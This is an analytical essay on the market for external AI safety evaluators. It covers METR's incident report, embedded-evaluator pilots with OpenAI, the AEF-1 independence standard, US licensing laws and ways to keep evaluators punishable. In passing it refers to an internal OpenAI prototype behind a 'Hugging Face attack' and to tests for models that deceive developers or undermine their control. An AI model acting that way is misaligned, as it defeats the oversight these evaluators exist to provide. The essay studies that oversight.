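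A footnote in the report is unusually direct evidence that dependence on access can affect an evaluator. METR relies on good relationships with AI companies, and the investigators wrote that they knew their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. They said this affected judgment calls they made in drafting, editing and redacting it, though they stood by their main conclusions. METR took no fee, but the worry is similar to an auditor's fear of losing a client.

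Personal ties add to the concern. Curi reports that a lead investigator is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who has joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR replied that Christiano joined after the investigation ended. Some White House officials and AI executives think the existing evaluators are too close to the leading companies. But the field is small, and people who have worked for a developer are often the best qualified to examine one.

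### The promises of September 2026

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI developers to slow down and proposed placing outside evaluators inside their companies to verify that they did. Evaluators at Anthropic would have access comparable to that of its own risk teams and could publish their findings. Anthropic could remove sensitive information from a report, but could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable. Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar pledge the same day, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

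The best argument for such "embedded" evaluators is that testing a finished model comes too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face incident happened much earlier in development, so a check just before release could not have caught it. Apollo would gain work if labs embedded evaluators, but it is right about this incident, because the main model involved was an internal prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

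Critics fear that embedded evaluators will start to think like employees. Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor at Newcastle University, told Krywko that the arrangement was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Chiodo agreed that evaluators who make friends at the company will find it harder to criticise it. But he also thinks evaluators mainly need access to people, because a million documents can be as useless as none. Evaluators probably can't get enough time with staff without some risk of becoming too friendly.

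OpenAI set out its own conditions on 22 September, including time to fix problems before an evaluator publishes them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). The delay is sensible for a security flaw that hackers could use, but less so for a finding about how well the company manages risk.

Confidentiality soon also became an issue for OpenAI's own staff. *OpenAI Fires Safety Researchers as Confidentiality and AI Oversight Collide* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported on 2 October that the company had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly mishandling confidential information. Abdullahi wrote that the case raised questions about oversight and independent testing.

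Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, takes OpenAI's dismissals as proof that self-policing is dangerous. Outsiders can't really tell whether the dismissals were justified, since the information at issue is confidential. But even justified dismissals could weaken outside evaluation. METR's investigators relied on OpenAI staff to explain how the company had assembled its data, and staff who fear for their jobs may tell the next team less.

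On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its first embedded evaluators. Their assignments differ:

- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. It also has a preliminary agreement to test the company's monitoring.
- Apollo will check whether training encourages models to undermine their developers' control, and whether OpenAI would notice.
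- Transluce will review OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behaviour.
- Goodfire will study the internal workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks more like contract work than independent evaluation.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the evaluators, decides whether to grant requests for more access and can ask for redactions. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers its computing costs. Transluce can tell readers which requests OpenAI refused and whether the refusals affected its conclusions. It can also complain to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the full report.

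But Transluce is not allowed to publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which is probably the most serious restriction. If Transluce had found warning signs in the prototype behind the Hugging Face attack, it could have told the committee but not the public.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses Apollo's right to explain the limits on its work. OpenAI cannot ask Apollo to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. But Apollo can publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

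NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that many safety researchers thought the programme fell far short of Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz agreed but welcomed it, because the evaluators are credible and nobody had forced OpenAI to invite them. That seems fair, especially as OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow the pilot with broader access in early 2027, though OpenAI could decide not to.

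Publication has also caused trouble at Anthropic. Kalkar and colleagues say tensions over publishing findings already threaten the independence of the evaluations the two companies promised.

### The AEF-1 standard and its critics

Evaluators have tried to set minimum conditions for their own independence, and their main standard is AEF-1, from the AI Evaluator Forum. As Adan and colleagues summarise it, an evaluator must at least be able to put open-ended questions to the model, and should preferably have access to its internal workings. The evaluator also needs enough computing power and time for thorough tests, and freedom to choose its methods and present its results. Transluce will use the standard to disclose the conditions of its OpenAI pilot.

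Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that the standard's rules on conflicts of interest have many gaps. The rules cover work that evaluators do for the developer or its direct competitors during the evaluation, but do not specifically cover jobs they recently left or hope to get. The journal *PNAS*, by comparison, treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

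Bak-Coleman gives several examples of potential conflicts of interest. One person on METR's assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job with Anthropic at the time, yet the form could truthfully record that nobody on the team worked there. METR seems to have disclosed the talks elsewhere, but AEF-1 did not require it to. Goodfire will assess OpenAI although Anthropic, OpenAI's direct competitor, invested in Goodfire in 2025. If Anthropic still holds the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not rule out the assessment.

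These gaps look easy to close because other professions have rules to copy. Bak-Coleman's point about future access is harder to address. An evaluator that wants a developer to invite it back has an incentive to be lenient, as METR acknowledges in a footnote to its report, and disclosing that incentive does not remove it. A developer could not use future access as leverage if the law required it to admit evaluators chosen by someone else.

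### What US laws and bills require

American lawmakers use the term "independent verification organization" (IVO) for an evaluator that a public body has licensed or designated. Kalkar and colleagues surveyed the laws and bills as of October 2026:

| Law or bill | Status | Must developers undergo evaluation? | Who licenses or designates evaluators? | Penalties for evaluators in the survey |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
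| California SB 813 | Passed September 2026 | No | Government Operations Agency | None listed |
| California AB 1405 | Passed September 2026 | No, but AI auditors must register by 2029 | The same agency keeps the register | None listed |
| Illinois SB 315 | Passed July 2026 | Yes, large frontier developers every year from 2028 | Nobody specified | None listed |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Passed May 2026 | No | Department of Consumer Protection, up to five IVOs | None listed |
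| Ohio HB 628 | Introduced December 2025 | No | Attorney General | Loss of licence |
| Great American AI Act | Federal draft, June 2026 | Provides for audits of frontier models twice a year | Mainly CAISI | None listed |
| FRONTIER AI Act | Introduced in Congress, July 2026 | Yes, very large frontier developers twice a year | Department of Commerce | None listed |

Virginia has also passed a law, but it only commissions a study of whether IVOs would be useful.

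California's SB 813 sets requirements for becoming an IVO but does not require any developer to hire one. An organisation must show expertise, independence and documented methods. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the state agency must certify IVOs by 1 January 2028. Connecticut's pilot is also voluntary, but a company whose system passes can use the result as supporting evidence in a civil lawsuit. This might attract companies that fear being sued, though it might also lead them to look for the most lenient of the five IVOs.

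Illinois does the reverse, requiring audits without keeping a list of approved evaluators. Auditors must be "competent" and financially independent of the developer, but the law names no body to license them. A developer could perhaps hire a California-certified IVO. The requirement guarantees evaluators some work, though only a handful of companies are likely to count as large frontier developers.

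Ohio's bill is the only one for which Kalkar and colleagues mention a penalty. The state could withdraw an IVO's licence if the organisation lost its independence or its methods became obsolete. The survey covers only notable provisions, so the other laws may contain penalties too, and an agency that designates IVOs can presumably also remove them. But none of these agencies has a record of inspecting and disciplining evaluators, and for now a developer can end an evaluator's inside access more easily than any regulator can. Brundage and colleagues want a body modelled on the PCAOB to inspect and discipline evaluators, with the power to revoke their accreditation.

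The federal draft would also protect IVOs from lawsuits unless they were guilty of wilful misconduct, so people harmed by a dangerous model could not sue an IVO that had carelessly approved it. This goes further than the exemption that US rating agencies once had, which covered only expert liability for ratings in registration statements. Immunity would encourage new evaluators to enter a risky business, and a small nonprofit could not survive a large claim. But with little regulation, lawsuits are one of the few outside pressures on an evaluator to be careful. Brundage and colleagues suggest narrower protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow established practices.

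The draft would also override some state AI laws. Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which Kalkar and colleagues criticise for setting a very high bar for government action. The government could act only if an evaluation found an imminent risk that an AI-enabled biological weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of control would kill at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. In September Curi described a consensus that Washington was unlikely to act soon, and the White House preferred to let the industry police itself.

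## How far the argument applies to AI evaluators

AI evaluators are scarce, but the too-few-to-fail argument mostly doesn't apply to them yet. Developers can usually release a model without an evaluator's approval, and no regulator has tried to punish an evaluator. This could soon change, because Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028. If other governments follow before there are many more evaluators, regulators may face the same problem with evaluators as with the Big Four.

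| Premise | Now | Once evaluation is compulsory |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Clients must have the service | Mostly false | True, unless the law excuses developers who can't find an evaluator |
| 2. Few firms can supply it | True | Probably true at first |
| 3. A severe sanction may destroy a firm | True, and a mild one might too | True for small specialists, false for big consulting firms |
| 4. Losing one firm would do great harm | Mostly false | Depends on rivals and government institutes |
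| 5. Regulators therefore hold back | No evidence | Likely if the first four hold |
| 6. Firms know this and take less care | No evidence | Possible, but dependence on developers may matter more |

### Need and supply

A developer that disagrees with its evaluator today can test its own model and release it anyway. Brundage and colleagues hope insurers and government buyers will start to insist on outside audits, but this pressure is still far weaker than a listed company's legal duty to have its accounts audited. Even a legal duty can achieve little, and the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* cites a 2021 New York City law on audits of AI hiring tools, which seems to have been too narrow to change what employers did.

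Evaluators are in short supply. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that specialist nonprofits and government institutes together had only a few hundred full-time employees working on the safety of the most capable models. Specialisation reduces the choice further. Suppose there are eight evaluators of equal size, two in each of four specialities such as biological weapons or deception. The concentration index for the whole market is 8 × 12.5² = 1,250, which looks healthy, but within each speciality it is 2 × 50² = 5,000.

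New evaluators can enter the market more easily than new audit firms. An auditor of multinationals needs staff in dozens of countries, while METR has 25 technical staff. Brundage and colleagues suggest training academic researchers, including graduate students, who already have many of the skills needed.

Access is harder for a new evaluator to get, because the developer has to grant it. When a client withholds records, an auditor can qualify its opinion or refuse to give one. Kalkar and colleagues want "insufficient evidence" to be a valid result of an AI evaluation too, so that a developer cannot pass by withholding information. That would give evaluators some of an auditor's power, but only if a law or a large customer attached consequences to the result.

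### Three clients or two thousand

The biggest difference from auditing is the number of clients. In a hypothetical example, an evaluator has three clients that each pay £4 million a year, while an audit firm has 2,000 clients that pay £1 million each on average.

| | Evaluator | Audit firm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yearly fees | £12m | £2bn |
| Average client's share of fees | 33% | 0.05% |
| Fees after losing one average client | £8m | £1.999bn |
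| Clients that would need a replacement if it closed | 3 | 2,000 |

If an AI evaluator has three clients that each pay £4 million, and its costs are £10 million, mostly salaries, losing one client turns a £2 million surplus into a £2 million deficit. If one developer took offence at a report and left, the evaluator would lose a third of its clients, the same share of listed clients that ChuoAoyama lost after a regulator suspended it.

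According to Brundage and colleagues, other professions typically treat a client as a threat to an auditor's independence once it supplies 10% or 15% of yearly fees. An evaluator whose clients all paid the same would need at least ten of them to stay within 10%, or seven to stay within 15%. There may not be that many leading developers. The evaluator could instead keep its three large clients and earn another £28 million elsewhere, so that each supplied £4 million out of £40 million. Brundage and colleagues accept that AI may need a higher limit.

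Sanctions that are mild for an audit firm could put an AI evaluator out of business. Leading developers each release a new model about every two months, according to a figure that Kalkar and colleagues cite, so an evaluator with three clients would miss about nine releases during a six-month suspension. If the law required an evaluation of each release, the clients would have to hire another evaluator and might not come back. A ban on new clients, by contrast, might not affect an evaluator that already works for every developer likely to hire it.

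Premise 3 therefore holds more strongly for small evaluators than for the Big Four. But closing a small evaluator would be much easier to manage. If it had three clients and three rivals of the same size each took one, each rival would have a third more work, the same increase as when four equal audit firms become three. A regulator could arrange three transfers individually, but not 2,000.

### What a regulator would fear losing

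If METR closed tomorrow, developers could keep releasing models. The public would know less about those models and a good team might break up, but its members could probably find similar work elsewhere. Government institutes could take over some of the testing. The UK AI Security Institute reports more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year in funding, according to Brundage and colleagues. No government has a comparable team that could take over a Big Four firm's audits.

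The earlier deterrence model shows how compulsory evaluation could change this. The figures are again invented. Suppose an evaluator saves £200,000 by skimping on a test and has a 10% chance of being caught. To deter this, the sanction must be at least £2 million. Suppose also that punishing the evaluator brings a public benefit of £20 million, and that each £500,000 of sanction raises its chance of closing by ten percentage points.

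While evaluation is voluntary, an evaluator's closure might do £10 million of harm. The benefit is larger than that, so the regulator would accept even certain closure, and the £2 million sanction is credible. Once releases depend on evaluators, closure might do £200 million of harm through delays and unchecked models. The regulator would then accept only a 10% chance of closure and could credibly impose no more than £500,000, a quarter of the amount needed for deterrence. A compulsory scheme could therefore make a small evaluator harder to punish even if the evaluator hasn't changed.

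Nobody can test premise 5 until some regulator has the power to discipline evaluators and a reason to use it. Even then, a regulator might be lenient for reasons other than a shortage of evaluators. Governments that want their own AI companies to beat foreign rivals may not mind an evaluator that approves models too readily. More evaluators would not fix that, just as more audit firms would not fix regulatory capture.

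Premise 6 also lacks evidence, and evaluators currently have little reason to expect protection from any government. METR's investigators worried that a harsh report might stop companies from inviting outsiders back, which is a concern about developers rather than regulators. For now, the small number of developers probably weakens evaluators' independence more than the small number of evaluators weakens their diligence.

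### When evaluators make the same mistake

Having several evaluators helps less if they all miss the same problem. Kalkar and colleagues warn of an ideological "monoculture", because evaluators and developers' staff often have similar ideas about AI risk. Evaluators may also share tools. METR's investigators relied on an OpenAI model to read records of OpenAI's agents, and if several evaluators used the same model for such work, they would all share its blind spots.

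Suppose three evaluators each have a 20% chance of missing a dangerous behaviour. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 0.2³, or 0.8%. Now suppose they share a method that fails 15% of the time, and all three miss the behaviour when it fails. Each can still have a 20% chance of missing it overall, but the chance that all three do is now just over 15%.

Shared errors would also make punishment harder, because a regulator could hardly suspend every evaluator at once. Common standards could make such errors more likely, although they make results easier to compare. Brundage and colleagues want a standard process but would let evaluators choose their methods. They also propose that a second evaluator with the same access sometimes repeat an audit. This would catch careless work, but would catch shared errors only if the second evaluator used a different method.

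### Europe's medical-device certifiers

The European Union relies on private certifiers, called notified bodies, to approve many medical devices before they go on sale. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2019) listed private certification of medical devices among the more hopeful precedents for AI, in contrast to rating agencies before the financial crisis. Europe's later experience with these certifiers was less encouraging.

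In 2010 French inspectors found that the manufacturer PIP had filled breast implants with industrial silicone, even though a private certifier had approved its quality system. The EU tightened its supervision of certifiers, and a 2017 regulation required all of them to qualify again under stricter rules. There were roughly 80 certifiers in the early 2010s, but only about 20 had qualified under the new regulation when it took effect in May 2021.

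Manufacturers needed new certificates even for existing devices. By October 2022 they had submitted about 8,100 applications and received about 2,000 certificates. The old certificates were due to lapse by May 2024, which could have taken safe devices out of hospitals. In March 2023 the EU extended the deadline to the end of 2027 for the riskiest devices and the end of 2028 for others, if manufacturers met certain conditions.

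The backlog grew partly because there were too few certifiers, but also because the regulation demanded more evidence and covered more devices, and many manufacturers applied late. The shortage of certifiers was temporary, since about 50 had qualified by 2025. But the EU made certifiers requalify just as demand for their work rose, and then had to choose between letting devices run short and extending the deadline.

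This is good evidence that strict licensing can create a shortage, and that governments then relax their requirements. It is weaker evidence for premise 5, because the EU extended the deadline for manufacturers but did not excuse failing certifiers. A government that required AI evaluations too early might also postpone the requirement. Small evaluators that had hired staff for the work could then run out of money before it arrived.

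### The first audits of large platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for a yearly outside audit. The audits check whether a platform follows the act's rules, including those on illegal content and advertising. Most of the first reports came out in late 2024.

Big Four firms did most of this work, although nobody had done such audits before and the subject had little to do with accounting. Exceptions included FTI Consulting, which audited X, and Holistic AI, a small AI assurance specialist, which audited Wikipedia. The large firms' advantages included plenty of staff, long experience of writing formal opinions, and existing relationships with big technology companies.

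Compulsory AI evaluation may also come to depend on a few firms that regulators are unwilling to close. The Big Four audit firms have already started to buy expertise. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) reports that Deloitte acquired Gryphon Scientific in 2024, a year after Anthropic hired the consultancy to test whether its models could help someone build a biological weapon.

AI evaluators would be easier to punish in one respect if they were big consulting firms. A regulator could take away Deloitte's licence to evaluate AI without closing Deloitte, so premise 3 would fail. Also, no AI developer would supply 10% of such a firm's fees. But the firm might earn far more from helping companies use AI than from evaluating it, and would have reason not to upset the developers whose products it recommends. The same few firms would also have conflicts of interest in another market,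 so an AI company that needed both an auditor and an evaluator could have even less choice.

Platform audits also mostly compare a company's conduct with a list of legal duties. Finding out whether an AI model is deceiving its developers takes more specialised research skills, so small evaluators will probably keep an advantage there, perhaps as subcontractors.

### The EU code's exception

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI excuses developers when evaluators are in short supply. The European Commission released the code on 10 July 2025 as a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Its *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) applies only to developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones. Brundage and colleagues report that many leading developers had signed the code by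 January 2026, but Meta and the Chinese companies had not.

The Decoder reported that the code's first draft called for independent testing before release, for instance by the EU's AI Office and outside evaluators. The July 2025 text still requires outside evaluation, in Appendix 3.5, with two exceptions. According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a developer doesn't need an outside evaluation if its model is "similarly safe" to one already shown to comply with the code, or if it can't appoint a suitably qualified evaluator.

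The developer must look for an evaluator early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days. The developer itself decides whether the model's risks are acceptable, and if it finds no evaluator, it must account for the added uncertainty in that decision.

The exception makes premise 1 false even for developers that have signed. A regulator could put an evaluator out of business without stopping any releases, so it would have less reason to be lenient towards the evaluator. But the public would bear the risk of models going on sale with no outside check.

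The exception also gives a developer that dislikes scrutiny a reason to prefer a shortage of evaluators. It could offer evaluators poor terms or too little time and then report that none that was qualified had accepted. It would help to excuse only developers that had offered reasonable terms, and to have a public institute test the model whenever the exception applied. Still, some exception was probably necessary in 2025, because there were so few evaluators that an absolute requirement might have delayed models for reasons unrelated to their safety, or discouraged developers from signing a voluntary code.

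### Competing private regulators

Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark have the most ambitious plan for increasing the supply of evaluators. Hadfield is a law and economics scholar, and Clark works at Anthropic, which the plan would regulate. In their "regulatory markets", a government decides what outcome it wants and licenses several private regulators to achieve it. Every AI company must hire one of these regulators, which compete for clients and can set rules, run tests and impose fines.

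Proponents of regulatory markets argue that governments can't write detailed rules fast enough to keep up with AI, and that industry standards leave public choices to private companies. A market for regulation would attract investors and engineers to work on regulating AI. Governments would also find oversight easier, because they could watch five or ten private regulators instead of perhaps a thousand companies, and each regulator would have an incentive to report rivals that cheated.

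In one of their examples, a government wants to stop terrorists from using advanced models to make biological weapons. It sets a date by which every developer must have a contract with a licensed testing company. A group of experts licenses companies whose tests justify "high confidence" that a model would resist the best known attacks, and raises the standard as researchers learn more.

Private regulators that depend on winning clients might compete by being lenient, as rating agencies may do when borrowers shop for ratings. Hadfield and Clark answer that the licence sets the quality they must meet, so they can compete only on cost and efficiency. This works if the government can measure the outcome. It can count crashes by self-driving cars, but counting biological attacks would mean waiting for them to happen, so it would have to judge the quality of the tests directly, which is the kind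 of technical work that governments were supposed to be bad at.

Hadfield and Clark also warn that the market may be too small. If only two or three companies develop a type of AI, there aren't enough clients for several private regulators to have several each and face a real risk of losing some. They add that a private regulator must believe it could lose its licence, which requires enough competitors and clients that can switch easily. Limits on market share might help, as might a global market in which one private regulator could hold licences from many countries.

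A handful of developers can support only a few private regulators. Suppose there are six leading developers and a private regulator needs three clients to survive. If each developer hires one regulator, the market supports only two. If the law makes each developer hire three, one for each of three risks, there are 18 contracts, enough for six regulators. But if each regulator specializes in one risk, there are still only two per risk.

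*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) uses game theory to work out how governments should pay private regulators. In its model, a private regulator chooses whether to invest in good tests, and developers see its choice before deciding how safely to behave. Paying the regulator a bounty for each unsafe developer it catches backfires. Suppose good tests cost £1 million and the bounty is £3 million. Developers that face good tests behave safely, so the regulator catches nobody and loses £1 million. It does better by not investing, and then developers take risks.

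Bova and colleagues recommend always paying private regulators except when they miss unsafe behaviour they should have caught. With the same figures, a careful regulator earns £3 million and keeps £2 million, while a careless one earns nothing if the government discovers what it missed. This is a useful alternative to revoking licences because the government can withhold payments easily and repeatedly. But someone in government still has to find the mistakes, and the model assumes 50 private regulators and 50 AI companies, which is far from the present market.

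### An overseer with fixed penalties

Kalkar et al. and Brundage et al. both want a body that oversees evaluators much as the PCAOB oversees auditors. Under Kalkar et al.'s proposal, this body would check the most consequential evaluations, any that drew credible complaints, and a random sample. It would not do evaluations itself, so it would not be judging its own work.

The small number of AI evaluations is an advantage. In the invented example above, a 10% chance of detection required a £2 million sanction, but the regulator could credibly impose only £500,000. If the overseer checked enough work to raise the chance to 40%, £500,000 would be just enough. The PCAOB could never inspect 40% of audits of listed companies, but an overseer with a few dozen evaluations a year might manage it.

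The overseer's inspectors would have to come from the same few hundred people, though. Hiring 20 of them might take as much capacity from the field as closing a small evaluator, and the inspectors would know most of the people they inspected. A change of government could also weaken the overseer quickly, as happened to the PCAOB in 2025. Brundage and colleagues suggest having several governments appoint its board, which would protect it from any one of them but might leave it unable to act when they disagreed.

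Kalkar and colleagues also set out a range of responses to bad work:

1. For a minor problem, the evaluator gets a deadline to correct it.
2. For a conclusion that the evidence does not support, it must redo the analysis or run more tests at its own expense.
3. For serious or repeated failings, it receives no new assignments while the overseer reviews its licence.
4. If it still falls below the minimum standard, it loses the licence.

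Licences would cover particular kinds of work, so an evaluator could lose the right to test for one risk and keep the rest of its business. Most of these steps are mild enough that a regulator could use them without much fear of forcing an evaluator to close. Writing them into law in advance would make them even more credible, because the regulator would have less freedom to back down.

A reluctant regulator could get around fixed penalties by calling a serious failing minor. Publishing each decision with its reasons would make this harder, but deciding how serious a failing is will always take judgment. Redoing a large evaluation could also bankrupt a small nonprofit, which would make the second step almost as severe as the fourth.

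### Pooled fees

Developers could pay into a common fund whose administrator would choose and pay the evaluators. Kalkar and colleagues propose an administrator that neither developers nor evaluators control. A developer could object to an evaluator with a documented conflict of interest or a lack of qualifications, but could not pick a friendlier one. The fees would be compulsory, like those that US drug companies pay towards the government's review of new medicines.

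This would largely solve the problem of the evaluator with three clients. If one developer disliked a report, the fund could send the evaluator to another developer, or back to the same one. The third step in the list above would also become a real penalty, because every evaluation would be a new assignment. The fund could reserve money for repeat tests and incident investigations, and give grants to new evaluators.

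But each evaluator would have one paying client, the fund, instead of three. An administrator with only two qualified evaluators for a task would need to keep both in business, and might be slow to report that one was doing poor work. The too-few-to-fail problem would then move from the regulator to the administrator. Pooling fees would not give evaluators access to developers, so the law would have to guarantee that as well. The evidence for other payment models is thin, and Brundage and colleagues recommend more research instead of endorsing one.

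Pooled fees still seem worth trying early. AI evaluation has few established firms to resist the change, whereas auditors and rating agencies have depended on client fees for decades.

### Public capacity in reserve

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared nine systems of inspection and audit in high-risk industries, including aviation and nuclear security. Governments did more of the work themselves where the possible harm was great, the information was sensitive and a few companies dominated the market. The study did not measure which systems worked best. It recommends that public bodies take a direct part in the most safety-critical tests of AI models and leave much of the rest to supervised private evaluators. A large jurisdiction might need hundreds of public staff for this.

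Public institutes could be the best answer to premise 4. If a private evaluator lost its licence, an institute could take over its most urgent tests while developers found a replacement. Unlike spare auditors, institute staff would have useful work between closures, such as doing research, developing tests and checking private evaluators' work. They would have to drop some of that in an emergency.

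A government that hopes to benefit from its AI companies may be a poor judge of them. Its institute might face pressure to approve a national champion's model or to keep a bad result secret, and voters would find the institute harder to punish than a private firm. Public institutes also recruit from the same pool of people as private evaluators, so a large one could cause some of the shortage it was meant to relieve. Both objections are weaker if the institute is mainly a backup and private evaluators still do most of the routine work.

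### Licensing in stages

Strict licensing now could create the shortage that makes evaluators hard to punish. No agreed tests exist yet for many of the risks, so a demanding exam might mostly reward evaluators that are good at paperwork. If only two evaluators passed, both would know that the regulator had little choice but to keep them.

Kalkar and colleagues therefore propose licensing in stages. At first the overseer would check only what it can already judge, such as technical expertise, conflicts of interest and record-keeping, and would require less paperwork from small evaluators. It would require particular test methods only after researchers had shown that those methods work. Brundage and colleagues similarly suggest several levels of accreditation, and would let unaccredited people contribute to audits in limited roles.

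A low entry standard is risky too, because it could let in weak evaluators that charge little and approve almost anything, as BF Borgers did in auditing. If developers came to depend on them, a regulator might find it hard to raise the standard later. Licences that expire after two or three years would make this easier, because the regulator could decline to renew one without proving misconduct.

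Whether a law licenses evaluators before it requires evaluations matters as much as how strict the licensing standard is. The EU made device certifiers requalify and manufacturers seek new certificates at about the same time. The American states risk something similar, since California has until January 2028 to certify its first evaluators and Illinois will require audits that year, though not necessarily by certified evaluators. A safer law would license evaluators first, then require evaluation for each risk only once at least three independent evaluators could test for it. Developers might then try to delay the requirement by denying new evaluators access, so the law would need to give licensed evaluators access from the start.
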